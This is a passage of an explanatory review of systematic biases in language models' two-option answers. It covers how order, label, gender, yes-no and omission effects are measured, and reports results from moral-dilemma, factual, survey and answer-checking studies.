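# Systematic biases of language models in yes-or-no and either-or decisions

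## What counts as a bias in a two-option choice, and how it is measured

People increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make decisions with two possible outcomes. A company may ask a model whether a post breaks its rules, or which of two job applicants to interview. Researchers ask models similar questions to study them, for instance to learn whether a model approves of breaking a promise to save a life. A binary choice task is a question that allows only two answers, which are either yes and no or two listed options.

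A model's answers often favor one option for reasons unrelated to the content of the question, which is a systematic bias. For example, the model may answer "no" more often than "yes" whatever the topic, or pick whichever applicant is listed first. This matters because people usually read the answer as the model's judgment of the post or the applicant, and they can't tell from a single answer how much the page layout affected it.

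### How a model produces a yes or a no

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. After a question about a loan that ends "Answer yes or no", it might assign 0.62 to "Yes", 0.35 to "No", and the remaining 0.03 to thousands of other tokens. The software running the model then picks one token, and a setting called temperature controls how. At temperature 1, the software samples from the probabilities unchanged, so the same prompt yields "Yes" about 62 times in 100. Lower temperatures widen the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token.

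An experimenter can ask the same question many times and count the answers, or read the model's probabilities for each answer directly. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, added up the probabilities of the variant spellings of "Yes", did the same for "No", and recorded the larger total as the answer. This method works only if the experimenter has access to the probabilities and the model answers straight away. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so the answer depends on which reasoning the model happens to generate, and the experimenter has to ask repeatedly and count.

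Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness, because this rounds every probability to 0 or 1. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions. Its average score is 2/3 at temperature 1 but rises to 3/4 at temperature 0, where it always answers correctly if its chance of being right was above 1/2. Temperature 0 can also exaggerate or hide a bias. If a model picks applicant X with probability 0.55 when X comes first and 0.45 when X comes second, the difference is ten points, but at temperature 0 the model always picks whichever applicant comes first. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the model picks X in both orders at temperature 0, which hides a thirty-point difference.

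The probabilities come from two phases of training. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. The second phase, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning on human judgments of which answer is better, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, summarises the contributions of these stages as form, taste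 and judgment.

Any of these stages could add or remove a bias towards one answer. To separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version, as Bhatt and Ivanova did with eight pairs. This is possible only when the developer has released both versions.

### Telling bias from noise and from preference

Suppose a model chooses loan applicant X over applicant Y in 80 calls out of 100. Some of those 80 choices may reflect a real preference, meaning that something in X's file makes the model more likely to choose X regardless of the order in which the applicants are listed. Others may occur only because X was listed first. The 20 choices of Y show random inconsistency, which is normal when sampling tokens at temperature 1.

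Averaging over repeated calls reduces a model's inconsistency but not its bias, because the bias shifts the answers in the same direction each time. A model that always picks the first applicant will look perfectly consistent until someone reorders the list. Models often repeat the same answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put identical rating questions about moral dilemmas to 23 configurations of ten models, all at temperature 1, and in 40% of cases every repetition gave the same answer. This consistency may come from a settled preference or from a habit of answering a certain way, and repetition cannot distinguish the two.

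Here, "preference" means only what remains of a model's choice between two courses of action after averaging out the irrelevant features. The technical term for this is "stance", and a model can have a strong stance and still be wrong.

### The flip pair

To separate stance from bias, an experimenter needs the same question in two versions that differ in one irrelevant feature. Huang's name for this is a flip pair. In the loan example the feature is order, and the model sees each version 100 times:

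| Version | Chose X | Chose Y |
|---|---|---|
| X first, Y second | 80 | 20 |
| Y first, X second | 40 | 60 |

Write p₊ for the probability of choosing X when the feature is on X's side (here, when X comes first) and p₋ for the probability of choosing X when it is on Y's side. Huang then defines two quantities:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here, z measures the stance and b measures the bias, and both run from −1 to +1. With p₊ = 0.8 and p₋ = 0.4, z is 0.2 and b is 0.4. Over all 200 trials, the model chose X 120 times, or 60%, which is ten points above an even split; z is twice that distance. It chose whichever applicant was listed first 80 + 60 = 140 times, or 70%, which is twenty points above an even split; b is twice that distance. The model therefore mildly favours X, but it favours whichever applicant is listed first more strongly. Testing only with X listed first would have given 80%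 for X, while testing only with X listed second would have given 40% and led a reader to conclude that the model preferred Y.

Answers to the two versions of a question have to be paired by content, which is easy to get wrong with yes-or-no questions. If a model answers "no" 80% of the time both to "Do you approve of this plan?" and to "Do you oppose this plan?", then p₊ = 0.2, because "yes" favours the plan in the approve version, and p₋ = 0.8, because "no" favours it in the oppose version. This gives z = 0 and b = −0.6, meaning the model has no stance on the plan but a strong bias towards "no". A second model answers "yes" 90% of the time in the approve version and 10% of the time in the oppose version. It favours the plan equally often in both, so p₊ and p₋ are both 0.9, b = 0 and z = 0.8. Subtracting one rate of "yes" from the other also gives 0.8, which could be mistaken for a bias when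 it is the model's stance.

A simpler score is common for factual questions. Bhatt and Ivanova use a set in which half the correct answers are "yes", subtract the number of "no" answers from the number of "yes" answers, and divide by the number of questions. This is arithmetically the same as b with "the correct answer" as the content, and it equals the model's accuracy on the yes-items minus its accuracy on the no-items. The score is slightly looser than one based on true flip pairs, because one of their question sets includes whether an iguana basks in the sun and whether a trolley does, which are separate questions rather than versions of the same one. Average accuracy can hide the bias. A model that gets 95% of yes-items and 45% of no-items right has an average accuracy of 70%, but its b is 0.5. For this reason, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*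 (2026) uses the lower of the two accuracies as its baseline.

Because both probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, the sizes of z and b can never add up to more than 1, so a model with a very strong stance can show almost no bias. Huang models this with an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The irrelevant feature shifts the model's position by a fixed amount, and the curve then converts that position into a probability. Suppose the feature moves the log-odds of choosing X by one unit in either direction. If the model is otherwise undecided, p₊ is 0.73 and p₋ is 0.27, so b is 0.46. If the log-odds already stand at 4 in favour of X, the same shift gives 0.99 and 0.95, so b is 0.04. Huang's data followed this pattern, with a model's answers to the two versions agreeing on dilemmas where it was decided and differing widely where it was nearly undecided. A small b on easy questions is therefore weak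 evidence that a model is free of bias, and two studies of the same model can disagree just because one used questions on which the model was less decided.

### Order, label and gender effects

The same subtraction works for any irrelevant feature. An order effect, which many papers call position bias, is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the prompt. If p₊ comes from the version that lists the option first, a positive b is a primacy effect, which favours the first-listed option, and a negative b is a recency effect, which favours the last. Studies in which models compare two texts often report a swap-flip rate instead, which is the share of pairs in which swapping the options reverses the winner.

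A label effect is a preference for an option because of its label, such as "A" or "Case 1". An option's label usually depends on its position. If the first applicant is always labelled "A", swapping the two applicants changes both their positions and their labels, so b measures the sum of the order and label effects. The two effects could cancel out if a model prefers the first option but also prefers the label "B".

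A gender effect is a change in the choice caused only by changing the stated or implied gender of a person in the prompt, even if the prompt describes just one person. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which covers hiring, loan decisions and other tasks, measures each effect as the difference in outcome rates between two versions of a prompt, such as one with a male applicant and one with a female applicant. The effects it lists, including those unrelated to gender, average 3.4 percentage points and range from 1.5 to 6.0. That is far smaller than the forty-point order effect in the loan example, but it might still matter to a lender who processes a million applications. Order effects are easier to interpret because position in a list is plainly irrelevant to a loan, whereas swapping a man's first name for a woman's can also change what the name suggests about age or background.

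The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which means presenting every item in both versions equally often so that the effect of the irrelevant feature cancels out in the average. The split has to be exactly equal, or nearly so. If X had come first in 60% of the loan trials, the model would have chosen X 64% of the time instead of 60%. With two features to balance, each item needs four versions (both orders under both labellings), and with three it needs eight. Yes-or-no questions need a fuller crossed design of this kind because the answer word, its printed position and the act of affirming otherwise all change together.

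Counterbalancing removes order bias from the average but not from individual decisions. An applicant whose file is shown to the model only once, in second place, is still subject to the 40% rate. Averaging can also hide the bias. If a model favours the first option on half the items and the last option on the other half, the mean of b can be zero even though order affected every answer. A careful study therefore also reports the size of b for each item.

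### Cohen's h

Percentage-point gaps are hard to compare when they sit at different places on the scale. A rise from 50% to 55% is a modest change, whereas a rise from 94% to 99% removes five sixths of the exceptions. Many of the studies therefore use Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions that the statistician Jacob Cohen popularised:

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

The arcsine transformation stretches the ends of the scale so that sampling error is about the same size everywhere on it. A rise from 50% to 55% gives h = 0.10, while a rise from 94% to 99% gives h = 0.29.

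By Cohen's convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing done with AI help, uses these labels, but *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), which compares physics students in the United States and South Africa, calls 0.5 "high". Cohen advised researchers to avoid the conventions when experience in their own field offered a better standard.

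The value of h also depends on which two proportions are compared, so it is worth checking which were used. In the loan example, X is chosen 80% of the time when listed first and 40% when listed second, and comparing these gives h = 0.84, a large effect. With the same data, comparing the 70% share of the first-listed applicant with an even 50% gives 0.41, which is below medium. Because h does not depend on the number of trials, it does not show whether the gap could be due to chance.

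### Repeated calls are not independent observations

Calls to a model cost little, so a study with twenty questions can report a hundred thousand answers. How much evidence those answers provide depends on what the experimenter wants to generalise to.

The 200 calls are enough to measure the order effect for this one pair of loan applicants. The usual formula gives b = 0.4 with a margin of error of about 0.12, so chance is very unlikely to explain the effect for X and Y. The calls provide very little evidence about other applicants, because this pair may have been unusually close, or X's file may have had an odd feature that mattered only at the top of the page. Testing more pairs would show whether the effect is general.

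Miller divides the variance of an average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. Asking each question more often reduces only the second part. In Miller's worked example, with right-or-wrong scores and difficulty spread evenly, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number could cut it by more than two thirds. Treating repeated answers to the same question as independent makes the error bars too narrow. So does treating different questions about the same text as independent. On one reading-comprehension test of Anthropic's models, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated that way.

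Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the design effect in arguing for analysis at the item level. With 20 items, 500 calls per item and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 250.5, so the 10,000 answers carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. If all 500 calls for each item gave the same answer, the 10,000 answers would carry exactly as much information as 20 independent ones.

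Huang made 1,353,104 calls but based the error margins on at most eighteen dilemmas per comparison, because more calls make each cell's estimate more stable without adding degrees of freedom. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related answers rather than single answers. For claims about models in general, the sample size is the number of models. With panels of 11 to 20 models, according to *GYROval*, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

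Detecting small effects takes many cases. By the standard approximation, an experimenter needs roughly 3,400 separate cases in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-point gender effect when acceptance rates are near one half. Flip pairs reduce that number because each case is compared with itself, so differences between cases drop out of b.

### What survey research found in people

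Most of these tools come from research on questionnaires, and studies of models often compare their results with its findings about people. One such finding is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it asserts. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that the effect is around 10%. The usual explanation is that people say yes to be agreeable or to avoid a confrontation. Bhatt and Ivanova offer a rival explanation, that people may say yes because they hear the word more often. Language models offer a way to test this rival explanation because they learn from the statistics of text.

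The other finding, on response order, comes from *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007), which pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys, each with two answer options and an average of 853 respondents. Half the respondents heard the options in one order and half in the other. The effect was measured as the share choosing an option when it came last minus the share choosing it when it came first, which is b with its sign reversed. On average, the last option gained 2.19 percentage points. The recency effect was significant in 19.2% of the experiments, and 1.8% showed a significant primacy effect. The shift was larger for questions that were hard to follow, and larger among people who had not finished high school (2.89 points) than among those with some college education (0.57 points). Holbrook and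 colleagues argue that hearing the second option interrupts any thought about the first, and that respondents in a hurry settle for the option still in mind. A model receives the whole question as text before it answers, so this explanation gives little reason to expect a shift of the same direction or size in models.

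## Moral dilemmas in which models answer "no" to opposite questions

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave chatbots moral dilemmas and found that they favoured doing nothing over acting. Most of them also favoured the word "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was phrased the opposite way. The two biases are easy to confuse because most questions about what to do ask whether to act, and answering "no" then means doing nothing.

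Omission bias is a preference for inaction over action when the consequences are comparable. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, illustrate it with surgery. An adviser with this bias lets a scheduled operation go ahead, but advises against scheduling the same operation if it is not already planned, even though the patient and the risks are identical. People have this bias too. Yeung, in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, pooled 21 samples and found that people judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions, by an average of 0.80 standard deviations (95% interval 0.52 to 1.09). A model that leans towards inaction may therefore just resemble the people whose writing it learned from, which is why Cheung and colleagues compared the models with human participants.

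### Models and people on the same 22 problems

Study 1 gave 22 problems to four models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The prompts asked each model either to advise someone or to answer as a human participant would.

Thirteen of the problems were moral dilemmas, in which someone could break a moral rule or cause harm for the greater good. Huang, who later reused these dilemmas, traces them to a set based on historical events, with titles such as "Tyrannicide", "Lifeboat" and "Rwanda". The other nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the group's.

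A model that simply followed moral rules would appear to have an omission bias if breaking the rule always required action. The materials partly control for this because several dilemmas also have a version in which the rule requires action and doing nothing serves the greater good. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, and *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they did so whether or not the action broke a rule.

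In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people. The figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* suggest that this, too, depended on inaction, with all of the extra altruism coming from cases in which the models could be altruistic by doing nothing. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. The difference between the models' two rates gives a Cohen's h of 1.4, well above the conventional threshold for a large effect.

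### Separating inaction from the word "no"

404 Media illustrates this result with the example of someone who has a useful job they hate, and two questions, "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" Staying is the inaction under both wordings, so this pair can show a preference for "no" but not for inaction. Testing for omission bias requires changing what happens if the person does nothing.

A dilemma about a roommate shows how to vary both. In one situation, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. In the other, the call has not started, and you are sitting with your roommate, who is asking for help. Each situation allows two opposite questions. The first three questions below follow 404 Media's paraphrase, and the last reverses the one before it. The final column gives invented rates for a model with a moderate amount of each bias.

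| Situation | Question | Answer that means inaction | Answer that means helping | Model says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the meeting to help? | No | Yes | 80% |
| On the call | Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? | Yes | No | 50% |
| With your roommate | Do you go to the meeting? | No | No | 90% |
| With your roommate | Do you stay and help rather than go to the meeting? | Yes | Yes | 40% |

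A model that always answers "no" acts in two of the four versions and helps in two. A model that always avoids action answers no, yes, no, yes, and one that always helps the roommate answers yes, no, no, yes. Because these three patterns differ, averaging over the four questions can measure each tendency separately. The invented model answers "no" 65% of the time, chooses inaction 70% of the time and helps 55% of the time, which is 15, 20 and 5 points above an even split.

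If the experimenter had asked only "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you go to the meeting?", which both ask about acting, the model would have said "no" 85% of the time. That is 35 points above an even split, the sum of its biases towards inaction and towards "no", and the answers would not show how much each bias contributed. People who ask a chatbot for advice probably tend to ask about the step they are considering, such as quitting or leaving, so both biases would usually push it towards "no".

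Study 2 applied this separation to the moral dilemmas, with 474 new participants. The researchers preregistered it, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting the data. According to Huang, the rewordings replaced the whole question with one about the opposite course of action. This produces natural questions, but it changes more than the meaning of "yes". For example, "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" draws attention to the failure to help, which a respondent might react to. Such differences should partly cancel out over many dilemmas, but there were only thirteen.

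### The size of the yes-no bias

The models again preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and most of them also leaned towards "no". The published abstract names no exception, but an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception. That version reports 490 participants in Study 2 instead of 474, and it tested the older Claude 3 and Llama 3.

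Study 3, also preregistered, took its dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Its 491 participants and the models considered situations like helping a roommate or choosing between a partner and friends. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models. Even the smallest gap for a model was more than twice the human average, so GPT-4o was not an exception here, as it may have been on the historical dilemmas.

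These gaps can be read as the change in how often a course of action is chosen when "no" selects it instead of "yes". If the action is chosen half the time on average across the two wordings, a gap of 33.7 points means that it is chosen 67% of the time under one wording and 33% under the other. On this reading, Cohen's h is 0.09 for people, 0.20 for the least biased model and 0.69 for the most biased, so the models range from a small effect to one between medium and large. People tend to agree with survey questions, so a model that had merely absorbed their habits would lean towards "yes" rather than "no".

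Answering "no" to both versions of an everyday dilemma is not always a contradiction. 404 Media describes the two versions as asking whether someone is in the wrong for doing X and whether they are in the wrong for not doing X. Someone who thinks both choices are acceptable should answer "no" twice. Similarly, a person with no view on a plan neither approves nor opposes it. But answering "no" to both "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?" is a contradiction. The human results suggest that finding both choices acceptable does not explain the whole bias, because participants compared on the same dilemmas showed a gap of only 4.6 points. The models may still be more permissive than people, and some of the measured bias could be a real moral view that either choice is fine.

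Models do not always refuse to act. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. GPT-4o said "yes" in 41.5% of replies and "no" in 30.7%, and most of the rest avoided a clear answer. The reasoning model o1-mini said "yes" in 99.2%. When the only way to save the group was to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never said "yes", while o1-mini said "yes" in 40.1% of replies and "no" in 19.4%. These results cannot measure a preference for "no" or for inaction, because "yes" meant acting in both questions. A model with a strong view on the trolley could also have a preference for "no" that is too weak to change its answer.

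### Omission bias across 218 dilemmas

Lee and colleagues object that thirteen pairs of dilemmas are too few for reliable estimates about individual models. Their benchmark, OMIT, has 218. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for permission, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless stopped, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second, so a model whose answers depend only on the outcome should give opposite answers.

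Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the overall lean towards "no" and inaction. The subtraction matters because a model that flipped a coin for each answer would say "no" twice on a quarter of the dilemmas without any bias.

| Model | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
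| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | +54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | +44.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | +42.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | +25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | +19.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | +15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | +6.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16.4 |

Seven of the eight models lean towards "no" and inaction, while Gemini-2.0-flash leans the other way. Within each family, the larger model (the number before "B" gives its size in billions of parameters) answers "no" to both opposite questions less often. The overall lean also falls steeply for Llama and Gemma. For Qwen it falls by only four points, because the larger model also answers "yes" to both questions less often. Most of Qwen's improvement is therefore in consistency, and the direction of its remaining errors changes little.

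OMIT cannot measure how much of this is omission bias. Both deer questions are about acting, so "no" always means inaction, and a model strongly biased toward the word "no" but not toward inaction would score just as badly. The roommate design needs four questions to avoid this problem, and OMIT has only two of them.

The rates also depend heavily on which dilemmas the benchmark includes. Lee and colleagues started with 657 usable pairs and had a language model answer each one from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. They kept a pair only if the answers consistently favoured one outcome from at least one perspective and the opposite outcome from another. On the 218 pairs that passed, the eight models answered "no" to both questions 30% of the time on average, compared with 17% on a random sample of all 657 and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. This fits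 Huang's finding that biases show most where a model is nearly undecided. The 30% therefore describes unusually contested dilemmas and would overstate the bias on an ordinary mixture.

Lee and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompt. Asking the model to reason before answering, or to state a relevant moral principle first, lowered the average rate of double "no" answers. Asking it to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, or to imagine the situation reversed, raised the rate. Lee and colleagues suggest that models choose inaction when uncertain and then justify that choice in their later reasoning. The first two prompts made answers more consistent overall but also produced more double "yes" answers, so part of the apparent improvement was a shift to the opposite bias.

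### Whether post-training causes the biases

Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chat model, and Centaur, which researchers tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat model had strong omission and yes-no biases and that the pretrained model and Centaur did not.

The pretrained model and the chat version share their original training on text, so any difference between them must come from what Meta did afterwards. This is better evidence than a comparison of two companies' chatbots, which differ in many other ways. Centaur is a useful control because it also received further training, and its results count against the idea that any additional training would produce the biases. But Centaur was trained on records of human choices, and people showed little yes-no bias in these studies, so that training would not be expected to create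 one.

Maier, a co-author, told Dolan that efforts to align the model with what a company and its users considered good behaviour had "induced" the biases. Preference tuning could plausibly have this effect. A rater who sees a cautious "no" to "Should I leave?" may well approve of it, and has no reason to check how the model would answer "Should I stay?" Training on such ratings could reward "no" to both questions without anyone noticing the contradiction. Study 4 did not test this mechanism, however. It compared finished models, and the difference between them could have come from example answers, human ratings or some later stage.

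Post-training may instead have amplified a bias the pretrained model already had. Pretrained models often give uncertain answers to direct questions. Suppose one says "no" 55% of the time, a bias small enough to miss in a modest sample. If post-training made the model more decisive and multiplied its log-odds by four, the rate of "no" would rise to 69% without any reward for saying "no". To tell this apart from a newly created bias, an experimenter would need to know how clearly the pretrained model distinguished between dilemmas, and whether its small biases were in the same direction as the chat version's large ones.

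All three models also belong to one family. Other companies use different example answers, raters and rules, and they have not released pretrained versions of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 that would allow the same comparison. The two Llama 3.1 chat models in OMIT had overall leans of 44 and 6 points even though both had been through post-training, so post-training alone does not determine how large the bias is. Some other decision biases seem to start before post-training. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence that models without fine-tuning already favour options that gave high rewards relative to their alternatives, sometimes over options that gave larger rewards in absolute terms.

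The published abstract says only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbot use. That is a fair reading of the evidence for Llama 3.1, but a reasonable guess for the other three models, based on their similar behaviour.

### Effects on users, and newer models

Cheung and colleagues measured the advice models give and did not test what people do with it. Maier told Dolan that it is still an open question whether the biases sway people in practice. Research that Maier cites suggests they might, because people rated a language model's moral advice as slightly more trustworthy and correct than an expert ethicist's. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied everyday moral dilemmas and reached the conclusion in their title, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. If people follow the advice only some of the time, a 34-point swing in what the model recommends would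 produce a smaller swing in what they do. How much smaller would depend on whether people follow advice more readily when it tells them to do nothing, which many may have been inclined to do anyway. An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning participants to see the advice a model gave under one wording or the other.

The four models in the main studies are now several generations old, so the sizes of their biases are weak evidence about current systems. Huang tested ten newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on most of the same historical dilemmas and found that the yes-no bias had several separable parts, which varied by model.

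## Yes-or-no bias on factual, survey and verification questions

Most of the chatbots in the moral-dilemma studies leaned towards "no". Models also show yes-no bias when they answer factual questions, stand in for survey respondents or check someone's work, but there the direction is much less consistent. The same model can lean towards "yes" on one set of questions and towards "no" on another.

### Factual questions

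Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 open-weight models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. One set of 2,100 questions asked about the properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Another 2,056 questions each followed a sentence of context, as in "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions in each set.

When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned towards "yes" on the first set, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards "no" on the second. Adding a one-line instruction and two solved examples also changed the direction in some cases. MPT moved from "yes" to "no" on the first set, and Falcon did the same on the second. The four models in each family all leaned the same way on a given question set and prompt, so something in their shared design or training seems to matter, but it can't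 be a fixed preference for one word.

These mixed results are evidence against the theory that people say yes only because they hear the word more often. Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that the human tendency is mainly social. That conclusion is a little hasty, because a model also learns which kinds of question usually get a "yes", so it could favor either answer while still following the frequencies in its training text.

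Post-training reduced the bias on these factual questions by 0.04 to 0.17 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas in Llama 3.1 it appeared to create a bias on moral dilemmas. Both results could be right. A model that answers nearly every factual question correctly has little room for bias, so post-training that makes a model better at answering questions will tend to shrink its bias on a factual test. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers that would limit bias in this way.

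### Agreeing and disagreeing

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun tested five models on 7,602 items from legal texts (3,394 in English, 755 in German and 3,453 in Polish). The neutral wording gave two options, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a contract clause. In other wordings, Braun asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

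In English, all five models chose the second option more often when they had to answer "no" to choose it than when the prompt named it. The increase ranged from 31% for Llama-3.3-70B to 203% for Mistral-Small-24B. When the question asked about disagreement, four of the five models also answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option. Braun concluded that English-language answers lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

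The published counts do not support the part about disagreement. "No, I don't disagree" means choosing the first option, so it should be compared with how often the model chose the first option under the neutral wording. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times under that wording and said "no" to the disagreement question 1,390 times, so answers with that meaning fell by about half. Braun instead compared the 1,390 with the 479 times the model had chosen the second option, which makes the fall look like a large increase.

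A better test treats "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" as a flip pair. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, or 50% of the time overall. Braun's English counts give these rates:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | "Yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
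| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the five models lean towards "yes", as people do, and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. In Polish, all five lean towards "yes", with "yes" rates from 53% to 81%. In German, the rates range from 43% to 67%.

In English, though, every rewording moved every model towards the second option, including the wording in which "yes" stood for it. This may be because the neutral question always named the same option first. If the models favoured whichever option came first, the neutral counts would overstate support for it, and any other wording would seem to move the models away from it.

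### Yes-or-no answers compared with ratings

In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models play survey respondents with given backgrounds and judge 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The models judged each statement both on a scale from 0 to 10 and with a yes or no. On the scale, 74.5% of ratings counted as support, compared with 60.7% of yes-or-no answers.

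Lu and colleagues then replaced the words with digits. Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did, an average of about 62%. Most of the drop therefore doesn't come from the word "no". A lean towards rejection that remains when the words and labels change may be a case of verdict attachment.

A second experiment, on the sentiment of 213 news headlines, gave a different result. The models rated 39.9% of headlines as positive on a six-point scale. Asked "Is this headline positive?", they said "yes" to 23.2%. Asked "Is this headline negative?", they said "no" to 59.3%, which also counts as a positive judgment. They answered "no" 68% of the time across the two questions, so the answer word strongly affected their judgments. The two rates of positive judgments average 41%, almost the same as on the scale, so the apparent lean towards negative judgments disappears. It reappears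 when the answers are the neutral letters K and L, with 24.6% of headlines judged positive. The evidence that the models lean towards negative judgments of headlines, separately from preferring the word "no", comes from that condition.

Part of the gap between yes-or-no answers and ratings could come from a difference in threshold. Lu and colleagues counted any rating above the midpoint as support, but someone who gives a statement 6 out of 10 might reasonably decline to say "yes, I support it". However, in one study they cite, members of Honduran households were 13% more likely to say "yes" in the two-option format than on a scale.

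### Checking whether an answer is right

Developers often use one model to check another's output, and a checker biased towards "no" rejects correct work. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) turned ordinary problems into such checks, such as "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" They measured precision, the share of a model's "yes" answers that were right, and recall, the share of correct answers to which it said "yes".

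Recall was usually much lower than precision. On questions that require combining several facts, Llama-3-8B had a precision of 86% but a recall of only 56%. On school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B responded "yes" to just 16% of the correct answers. One exception was Gemma-7B, which responded "yes" to 84% of the correct answers to the same problems, but also to most of the wrong ones.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 models opposite versions of the same question, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. The other questions covered truthfulness, grammar, and whether a reply gave usable help towards a prohibited goal. All four Llama models leaned slightly towards "yes", by up to 2.4 points, and all four OpenAI models leaned slightly towards "no", by up to 1.4. The Qwen models ranged from 18 points towards "no" to 2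 points towards "yes".

A model with a small overall lean toward "yes" or "no" can still contradict itself many times. GPT-5's lean was only 1.4 points, but it contradicted itself on about 6% of the pairs. Inconsistency also varied widely by task, with Qwen-2.5-14B contradicting itself on 71% of the toxicity pairs but only 4% of the grammar pairs. After adjusting for each model's overall lean, Hwang and colleagues found that models answered "yes" more often on toxicity and grammar, and "no" more often on truthfulness and prohibited help.

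### Questions the model cannot answer

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether missing knowledge causes the lean towards "no". For each of four models, they sorted questions from seven datasets by whether the model had correct knowledge of the answer, had incorrect knowledge or said it didn't know. They then asked each question both as a yes-or-no question and as a choice between two statements equivalent to "yes" and "no".

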